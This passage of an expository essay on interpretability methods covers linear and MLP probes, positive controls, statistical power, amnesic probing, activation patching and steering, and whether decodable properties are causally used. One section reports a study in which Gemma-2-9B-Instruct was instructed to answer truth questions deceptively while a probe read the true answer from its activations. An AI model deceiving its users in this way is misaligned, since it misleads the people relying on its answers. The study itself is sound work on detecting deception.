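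Sion then tested the probe on an easier task, naming states printed in the prompt, such as the first state reached by the chosen action. The probe could not do this reliably. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations read the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the recordings were sound. The problem was $e(c)$, because the labels were arbitrary strings whose out-of-context embeddings gave the probe too little to match against the vector. The 0.020 was therefore almost no evidence about rejected paths, and a positive control before the sealed test would have revealed this.

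### An answer found by elimination

Sion next replaced the out-of-context embeddings with the vectors the model computed as it read each label in the prompt. The probe then identified the first state on the chosen branch about 96% of the time, and the target in both mazes of a pair 69% of the time.

But each maze had only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A decoder that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one scored 0.818 on pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe aimed directly at the target. A high score therefore couldn't show that the vector contained anything specific to the rejected branch, and more data wouldn't have helped. Sion cancelled a second preregistered test before generating its mazes.

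In the redesigned mazes, the rejected branch forks. In one maze of each pair, state B leads to the reward and state C to a dead end, and in the other maze they are swapped. The model's correct choice, the candidate labels and the number of times each label appears are the same in both mazes.

In the main condition, the rules that differ come after the labels B and C. Because the model processes text from left to right, its vectors for the two labels are identical in both mazes, which Sion verified bit for bit. A decoder that uses only these vectors and the model's choice must output the same state for both mazes, so it is right exactly half the time. To do better, the probe has to use the vector before the answer.

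### The wrong chance level

Sion had planned to keep counting pairs in which both answers were right, with 25% as the chance level. That figure assumes that the probe's two guesses are independent. Since the correct answers are always opposite, an uninformed probe can score anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how its guesses are related:

| An uninformed probe's two guesses | Both right | Accuracy per maze |
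|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% |
| Always the same state | 0% | 50% |
| Always opposite states | 50% | 50% |

A probe that always makes opposite guesses for the two mazes is either right about both or wrong about both. When Sion simulated such guesses, the planned test gave a positive result every time, although the simulated probe had no information about the mazes.

Sion caught the error before recording any activations for the new mazes and switched to accuracy per maze, which is 50% in all three cases. The new significance test computes the difference between each family's average accuracy and 50%, where a family is a group of related mazes. It then repeatedly flips the signs of these differences at random and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In simulations without any information, the test gave false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time,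 in line with the intended 2.5%.

### From an inconclusive result to an interpretable one

Sion classed the first run as inconclusive. The probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.479, which looked like a clear negative result. But Sion had also required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch, from twelve candidates, with an accuracy of at least 0.80, and it reached only 0.399.

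One cause was the choice of layer. Sion had picked layer 56 by the probe's score on the target, but those scores were all near chance, so the choice was close to random. At layer 40, the positive control reached 0.752. The other cause was a shortage of data. The control's accuracy rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 mazes to 421 and then 852. If accuracy had levelled off at 0.4, that would have suggested the wrong kind of probe or the wrong location instead.

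For the second run, Sion added more mazes and chose the layer by the positive control:

| What the probe had to name | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch (0.80 required) | 0.399 | 0.886 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch (chance 0.50) | 0.479, p = 0.75 | 0.521, p = 0.18 |

The probe also passed a second control, naming the continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756.

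The final result is reasonable evidence that this probe, at this layer, can extract little about the rejected continuation from the vector before the answer, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a true accuracy of 55% would fit the data. If the true advantage were about two points, as observed, another test on 600 families would have had only a 35% chance of detecting it, and Sion decided not to run one.

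The controls are also limited because both concern the chosen branch, and the model might store facts about the rejected branch in a different form. When the rules that differ came before the labels, the same kind of probe identified the rejected continuation with an accuracy of 0.703, while decoders without the vector before the answer stayed between 0.445 and 0.517. In that condition, the model's activations do contain the information, and this probe can read it by combining the two sources. Because the prompt determines the right answer in every maze, the vector before the answer almost certainly also determines it. The null result therefore puts a bound on what this probe can decode but doesn't show that the information is absent.

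### Positions and layers where a test cannot work

A positive control can also show that a token position is unsuitable for a test. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much of a direction lies within a "moral subspace", spanned by three directions that separate moral content in a model's activations. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's answer, directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations scored above 0.557.

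The activations at that token varied in only about 15 effective dimensions. A random direction in a space that small typically has an overlap of about $\sqrt{3/14.7}\approx0.45$ with any three-dimensional subspace, which is as much as the moral directions had. A low score for another direction, such as the one for refusing a request, would not have been informative there. The activations at the words of the request had at least 40 effective dimensions, and the control worked there.

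The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) had Gemma-2-2B continue sequences such as the days of the week. The logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer, recovered the next item in fewer than 10% of cases at every layer before layer 19, but an MLP probe recovered it in 91% of cases at layer 5. A researcher who used only the logit lens, and only on the early layers, would have concluded that the model had not yet computed the answer.

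### A ladder of decoders

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested three decoders of increasing capacity on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. The tests covered six models, giving 72 combinations of task and model. The first decoder, the logit lens, needs no training. The second, a tuned lens, learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of a layer before applying the unembedding. The third is an MLP with 1,024 hidden units.

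A decoder passed if, at its best layer, the right token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10% of the time. The MLP also had to beat an identical MLP trained on shuffled answers by at least five percentage points.

| Lowest rung that read the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP | 5 |
| None | 5 |

Moving from the lenses to the MLP improved accuracy most clearly for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Each lens identified the right letter in 8% of cases, while the MLP did so in 91% and its control reached 35%. The letter was therefore present in a form that the model's own unembedding could not decode.

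Without the control, the MLP would also have seemed to read the colours of objects in all six models, with scores of 82% to 88%. But the control scored 88% to 99%, so this would have been a false positive. The task has only about eight colours, and an answer counts as correct if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, so a probe can succeed by ranking every colour word near the top, whatever the object.

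The result also doesn't show that the colours are missing. If a probe can get a nearly perfect score while ignoring the object, information about every object's colour could barely raise that score, so this test could hardly have detected the information. Object colour accounts for three of the five combinations that no decoder could read.

The other two are weak evidence as well. For synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the logit lens scored 9.1%, just short of the 10% threshold. For first letters in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP scored 33% and its control scored 31%.

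The MLP, the top rung, also misses answers that are known to be present. On past tenses in the base version of Mistral-7B, the logit lens scored 100% and the MLP 0%. The likely reason is that the MLP had to learn its outputs from scratch, and Nadaf tested it on words left out of its training. Nearly every verb has its own past tense, so the training included no examples of most of the answers in the test. Synonyms have the same problem. Nadaf concludes that decodable information is genuinely absent in some cases, but a decoder that fails this kind of positive control can't establish its absence.

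The competence check helps explain one strikingly low score. On prompts asking base Llama for a country's capital, the logit lens had the right answer in its top ten only 5.6% of the time. But the model itself answered just 8% of these prompts correctly without examples, compared with 84% after five worked examples, so it was usually not about to name the capital when the logit lens was applied. The MLP still found the capital in 40% of cases, against 12.5% for its control.

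### When an MLP and a linear probe disagree

If an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, this suggests that the property is present but entangled. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it began to answer a maths problem to predict whether it would solve it. At the highest of the model's three settings for how long it reasons, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and an MLP had an AUC of 0.76. The paper suggested that the information was still there but had become harder to separate linearly.

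Their other results don't follow this pattern. The table compares predictions of whether the most common of five answers would be right with predictions of the model's success rate on a different set of problems:

| Reasoning setting | Majority answer right, AUC (linear / MLP) | Success rate, rank correlation (linear / MLP) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
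| High | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.40 / 0.11 |

An MLP can imitate a linear probe closely, so a score of 0.11 where the linear probe gets 0.40 must come from poor training or overfitting. If these MLPs can fall that far short, a single comparison between one and a linear probe is unreliable. At the highest setting, the majority answer was right 92% of the time, which also left few failures for the probes to learn from. The 0.12 gap therefore doesn't yet establish a nonlinear encoding, though it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more data.

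In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found no such gap. They probed four audio models for seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing. Across 19 layers, the MLP's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and averaged 1.0 point below. They concluded that the linear probes decoded nearly as much as any probe could.

The comparison is fair evidence against a simple nonlinear encoding that an MLP could learn from the three speakers in each training set. It doesn't show that no probe could score higher, and the results from one model suggest that one could. At the first layer of Chroma-4B's backbone, the linear probe scored 57% and the MLP 56%. Twelve layers later, the linear probe scored 80%.

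Koduru and colleagues suggest that the backbone partly rebuilds the style from context. But each layer computes its vectors from the previous layer's, so the information about style was already somewhere in the first layer unless the backbone receives it by another route. The probes may have failed to detect it because they were given only an average over the audio tokens.

An MLP can also show a gain when there is no new information to find. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers and their routing, the internal weights that control which parts of the network contribute to an answer. Researchers had found that a probe better predicts whether the classifier is right when it uses routing as well as the classifier's confidence.

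Liang and colleagues kept the real routing and confidence values but drew new "right" and "wrong" labels at random, with probabilities that depended only on confidence. Routing therefore could not add any information about the labels beyond what confidence gave. The MLP comparison still showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations, while the linear comparison showed none.

The false gains came from the software's early-stopping option, which Liang and colleagues had switched on. It kept the version of each MLP with the best validation accuracy, although the comparison used the probes' log loss. On average, it selected the confidence-only probe after 18 rounds of training, instead of the 56 that would have given the lowest validation loss. This undertrained baseline made routing look useful. Choosing the version by log loss, with everything else unchanged, reduced the false gains from 50 in 120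 evaluations to none.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

A test that has been fixed to avoid false positives can still miss a real signal. Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal in the routing, worth about 0.007 bits, and the repaired comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A different test found it in 11 of the 20 attempts in one setting and 10 in the other. This test reassigns the routing vectors among images in a way that preserves their estimated relationship to the classifier's outputs, and retrains the probe after each reassignment. It then checks whether the probe does better with the real assignment than with the reassigned ones. Every probe has the same number of inputs, so extra inputs no longer put one side at a disadvantage.

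The size of the test set also limits what an experiment can detect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, examine this for audits that look for demographic bias in language models. When a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on a test set with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

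With 50 examples of each class, this is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is within one standard deviation of chance. The next table gives the approximate AUC a probe would need for an 80% chance of detection, in a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate:

| Test examples, half in each class | Smallest AUC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 |

In realistic text, only some examples carry any sign of the property. Hai and Li estimate the smallest share of such examples that a test can detect as

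$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $s$ is the distance between the two class averages relative to the spread within each class, $\delta$ is the false-positive rate and $1-\gamma$ is the chance of detection. The $z$ terms are the corresponding points of the normal distribution. For $s=1$, 1,000 examples and the error rates used in the table, the share is 16%. If only 5% of the texts mention a person's gender, a probe at chance level is the expected result even for a model whose vectors encode it. Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as "underpowered" and not as "unbiased".

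This calculation covers only what a probe could miss because of sampling error. It assumes that the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, in which case no probe can beat the best linear one. For a property like XOR, $s$ is zero, so no number of examples would help a linear probe.

Researchers can also state in advance how small an effect they are willing to ignore. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it significantly outperforms probes trained on shuffled labels and its average accuracy is at least 5% higher. A probe with a real 3% advantage would fail this test, so failing doesn't mean that the advantage is zero. Even showing that the advantage is below 5% requires a confidence interval whose upper bound is below 5%.

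### Can a ladder end in "absent"?

Billa takes a low score from an MLP probe to mean that the concept is "not yet represented", and concludes that no steering method can work. (Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output.) Yet in the five combinations where all of Nadaf's decoders failed, steering still produced the right answer 44% to 90% of the time.

Billa steered the model towards one particular answer, such as "Spanish", while Nadaf steered it towards performing the task by adding the average difference in activations between prompts with worked examples and bare prompts. Billa's prediction may still hold for the first kind of steering, but a low MLP score doesn't rule out every steering method.

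A high MLP score should also be interpreted carefully. On geography prompts, Billa's MLP scored 100%, the logit lens 28% and the model itself only 60%. The MLP may have learned some of the answers from its training labels, and a control task could measure how much it learned that way.

Trying more probes can't prove that information is absent. Each probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation, and combining these bounds never gives an upper bound. An untried probe might still succeed where the others failed, as the sinusoidal probes did on number embeddings.

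An experiment's design can, however, guarantee that information is absent. In Sion's redesigned mazes, the vectors for labels B and C are identical in both versions of a maze, but the right answer changes. Those vectors therefore contain no information about which state leads to the reward, and showing this doesn't require training a probe.

Without such an argument, a series of failed probes supports a more limited claim, which has to include the probe, its location, its training data and the control it passed. For Sion's last experiment, the claim would be that a probe at layer 40, trained on mazes from 700 families, correctly predicts the first state on the chosen branch 89% of the time but the rejected continuation at most about 56% of the time.

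## Does a decodable property play any role in the model's behaviour?

A property can be decodable from a model's activations as a by-product, with no effect on the model's output. A probe is separate from the model, so it can succeed whether or not any later layer uses the same information. Similarly, the noise of a laptop's fan reveals how hard the processor is working, but it doesn't affect the programs the laptop is running.

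### From decodable to represented

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, say that much of the field relies on what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false because decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also rejects the inference.

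For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), neural activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Decoding doesn't show that downstream regions use the information, because the classifier that extracts it runs on a researcher's computer and isn't part of the brain.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into three criteria for language models:

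- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding proposes that a model represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. The third matters because people often explain a model's mistakes by saying that it misrepresented its input. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, Harding would change the vector so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving their outputs for other properties unchanged. The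 explanation gains support if BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical".

The test for use removes information instead of correcting it. Nobody knows how the model's later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention $a$ on a vector $h$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$H(g_T(a(h)))>H(g_T(h)),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(g_N(h)\,\|\,g_N(a(h))\big)\approx 0$$

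Here $g_T$ is any successful probe for the target property that could plausibly resemble the model's own decoding, and $g_N$ is any such probe for another property. The intervention must make the target probes less certain and leave the others nearly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model uses the information.

Removing a property from a model's representations shows that the model was using it only if the output changes in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

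No experiment can train every plausible probe or check every other property, as Harding acknowledges, so evidence for use comes in degrees.

### Models keep information that their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes a property only when its task calls for it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made a training set of about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. A second training set of the same size contained a mixture of tenses. They trained a sentence encoder on each, then probed both for tense, with a baseline of 50%:

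| Word vectors at the start of training | Mixed tenses (%) | Past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |

The probe decoded tense almost as accurately from the encoder trained on a task where tense couldn't help as from the one trained where it could. Most of the tense information came from the pre-trained word vectors, but even without them the probe did equally well on both encoders.

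Ravichander and colleagues ran a stricter test on an artificial task. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the model had to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy considerably above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower for models with smaller vectors, although these models did the task just as well. Apparently, training doesn't remove harmless information when the vectors are large enough to hold it.

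These experiments show that a property can be decodable even when the model didn't need it in training. They don't quite show that the property has no effect on the model's output. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to a present-tense verb in some arbitrary way. Finding out requires changing the information and checking whether the output changes.

### Removing the property

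Elazar and colleagues introduced such a test in 2021 under the name "amnesic probing". As Barez and colleagues describe it, the test builds on a removal method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property at the chosen layer.
2. Delete the part of each vector $h$ that lies along the probe's weights $w$:
$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and delete its direction too, repeating until linear probes no longer find the property.
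4. Run the model's remaining layers on the altered vectors and measure how its behaviour changes.

Deleting any direction from a representation can do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues compared deleting the directions a probe uses to predict a property with deleting the same number of random directions. They found that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance to the task.

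Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied removal to a task simple enough for them to know which information matters. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. After "( [ {", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", so predicting it depends on which unclosed bracket was opened last (the "top of the stack"). They also probed for depth, the number of brackets currently open, and for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

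A linear probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance and an R-squared of −0.17, so they roughly followed the order of the distances but were less accurate than always guessing the mean.

Deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Deleting a two-dimensional distance subspace also had no effect, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested the role of the top of the stack by blocking the second layer's attention from a closing position to the matching open bracket. This lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4 points.

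Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the top of the stack but not depth or distance. The evidence that it uses the top of the stack is very strong and comes from blocking attention. The evidence that it doesn't use depth or distance is weaker, because it comes from deleting their directions from the vectors. When the researchers deleted the top-of-stack direction in the same way, the effect was also far smaller than that of blocking attention. The model needs the top of the stack to close the right bracket, so a small effect from this kind of deletion can't show that a property is unused.

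Timing may explain this. The probes read the final layer's output, and a deletion there comes too late to affect the attention step, which has already fetched the correct bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed probe-aligned directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes. The share of attention going to the correct bracket, normally about 0.98, then dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. They compared this drop with the earlier deletions but not with deletions of random directions, so it's unclear how specific the effect is to the probe-aligned directions. They think attention probably does use the geometry their probes found.

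### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction usually combines many features, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of simple statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, although only 40% of the model's answers were correct.

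The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the probe's score among features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same in both rankings, and 22 of the top 200. Then they deleted 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped:

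| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score, including activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the model's answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Part of the reason is that, under the formula, a feature can point in almost the same direction as the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active.

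Deleting 54 shared features instead of 16 raised the share of flipped answers to 27%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and deleted them on the other. Deleting shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features used only by the probe.

Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The pattern of flips also suggests that the model uses truth-related information. In one test on 800 statements, deleting the 16 shared features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of these 90 answers went from right to wrong. At most 45% of the model's original "True" answers were right, so a general shift towards "False" would have turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. The deleted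 features apparently make the model more likely to answer "True" when a statement is true, even when it has instructions to deceive.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output follows the copied activation.

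Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether language models plan rhymes in advance. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. If a probe can predict "night" from the vector at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the model may already have planned the rhyme.

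In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, linear probes at the line break clearly beat probes at the first word of the new line. But the vector at the line break might contain rhyme information just because attention copied it from "fright", without any later step reading it there. Ma and Rui therefore replaced activations with those from a version of the prompt ending in "fear". A successful patch produces a line such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the new line rhymed with the replacement word when they patched all layers at one position:

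| Model | Patched at the rhyme word (%) | Patched at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied noticeably on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, influence over the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. The effect at the line break peaked at 63%, with a wide 95% interval of 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. Replacing only the information these heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57% of the time.

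In the other two models, the rhyme is decodable at the line break, but patching it there has almost no effect. This is good evidence that those models mainly get the rhyme from the original word. The line break could still play a minor role, because the original word remained in place during the patch and could have outweighed the new information.

### A right answer behind a wrong one

Sometimes a probe finds the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. In the experiment by Karim and colleagues described earlier, the probe's accuracy on such trials was 73.9%. The prompts stated a value for one key, such as "apple", and later a value for another key, such as "banana". The 256 filler tokens between the two statements repeated the competing value 12 times. Karim and colleagues trained the probe on half of 800 trials and tested it on the other half.

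This was the best of four settings. With 512 filler tokens, the probe's accuracy was 39.0%. In a harder task, where the prompt changed the value of a single key several times and then asked for its first value, accuracy was 35.4% with 256 filler tokens and 12.4% with 512. All four results are well above the 2% expected from guessing, but only the best one supports the idea that the model usually "has" the answer when it gets the question wrong.

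Karim and colleagues describe the answer as encoded but not used. "Not used" may be too strong, because the model computes its output from the same final vector that the probe reads, and the encoded value could raise the right word's score without making it the highest. In a separate run of the 256-token setting, the right word trailed its strongest rival by an average of 1.8 on the model's logarithmic scale, or odds of about six to one. A gap of that size is compatible with the encoded value having some influence. With 512 tokens the gap was 7.3, or odds of more than a thousand to one, which leaves much less room for any influence.

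Restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. This remedy is useful, but it gives the model new evidence, so it doesn't show what happened to the original evidence. A more direct test would change the decodable value in the final vector on a failed trial and check whether the scores of the two words also change.

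### Does a low score show that a property is unused?

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This holds for an ideal observer that detects all the information in a representation, but a real probe can miss information that the model uses, as the sinusoidal probe did with OLMo 2 32B's number embeddings.

A model can also use a property that its output doesn't reveal. Suppose a model has to output whether two independent yes/no facts match. Changing either fact alone flips the answer, so the model uses both. But if each fact is true half the time, an observer who sees only the answer can do no better than chance at guessing either fact. A linear probe on a layer that stores only the result of the comparison would also score at chance on both.

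Amnesic probing can't test a property that probes fail to decode, because it needs a successful probe to find the direction to delete. Patching can still test the property, because it copies a whole vector from one input to another and doesn't need a probe. The two inputs should differ only in that property, since the copied vector also carries any other differences between them.

### Why successful steering does not settle the question

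Steering along a probe's direction can change the output as expected even if the model wasn't already using the property, because steering adds information that wasn't there before. Similarly, a student who writes down an answer the teacher gave them shows that they can follow a hint, but not how they would have answered without it.

A successful intervention shows that later layers respond to the added direction, but it does not show that they use it when the model runs normally. In Nadaf's experiments, steering worked even on tasks where no decoder could read the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through pathways unrelated to the mechanism under study.

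Patching only part of a vector can go wrong in a similar way. Take a vector with two coordinates. The first is 1 when a property holds and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second coordinate, which is 0 for every normal input, so the property is decodable but unused.

Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, where position perfectly predicts the property. Copying that position from $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$ produces $(0.5,0.5)$. The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output may change, which would make it look as if the model uses the property. Copying the whole vector produces $(1,0)$, which correctly leaves the output unchanged.

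Whole-vector patching is safer because the copied vector comes from a real run of the model. But the surrounding activations come from a different input, so the combination can still be unnatural. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information at Gemma's line break might influence the rhyme only when a patch inserts it.

### Removal can take too much and too little

Deleting a probe's direction assumes that the direction encodes only the target property. This can be false when the target is correlated with another property in the training data. In the earlier example, the target $T$ and nuisance $N$ added perpendicular vectors $u$ and $v$ to the representation. $T$ and $N$ matched in 90% of the training examples, and the probe's weights were $u+0.8v$.

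Suppose a model ignores $T$ completely. It answers "yes" when the vector's coordinate along $v$ is above 0.5, so its answer depends only on $N$. Deleting the probe's direction changes that coordinate as follows:

| $T$ | $N$ | Coordinate before | Coordinate after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no → no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | yes → yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 | no → no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | yes → no |

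Deleting "the $T$ direction" flips the model's answer when both properties are present, which is the case for 45% of inputs in the correlated data. A researcher who saw this would conclude that the model uses $T$, although it never does.

The same deletion also fails to remove $T$. The four combinations still have four different vectors, so a nonlinear layer could recover $T$ exactly. Training another linear probe on the same data wouldn't reveal this, because the deletion has made the two class averages equal, and *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can then beat a constant guess. If the model had been recovering $T$ nonlinearly, its behaviour might have stayed the same, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't use $T$.

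The damage here would violate Harding's condition on other properties, because a probe for $N$ would give different predictions after the deletion. Balanced training data would prevent the damage.

Copies of the information elsewhere in the model are harder to deal with, because a transformer can often retrieve it again from an earlier token. Deleting it at one position may then have no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues therefore stress that a model may have been using the information even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

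### When the causal test can no longer fail

Since models can store properties nonlinearly, a researcher could also intervene nonlinearly, by learning a map from the activations to new coordinates, one of which stands for the property, then changing that coordinate and mapping the result back. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues found that a complex enough map can match any network to whatever causal account the researcher has in mind. According to Barez and colleagues, this works even for a network with random weights.

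Suppose some vectors at a layer lead the model to write "is" and others lead it to write "are". A researcher claims that the layer represents whether the subject is plural. With no limits on the map between the layer's vectors and this property, the researcher can define "set the subject to plural" as "replace this vector with one that leads to 'are'". The output then changes exactly as the claim predicts, however the layer works, because the map was defined using the model's output.

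Limiting the map to linear functions makes it possible for a model to fail the test, but the test then misses properties that the model stores in another form. Researchers who claim that a model uses a property therefore have to state which interventions they allowed, much as those who claim that a property is decodable have to state the probe family. An untrained network is a useful control for both claims. If a family of maps is flexible enough to make an untrained network pass the causal test, then passing it is no evidence that a trained network uses the property.
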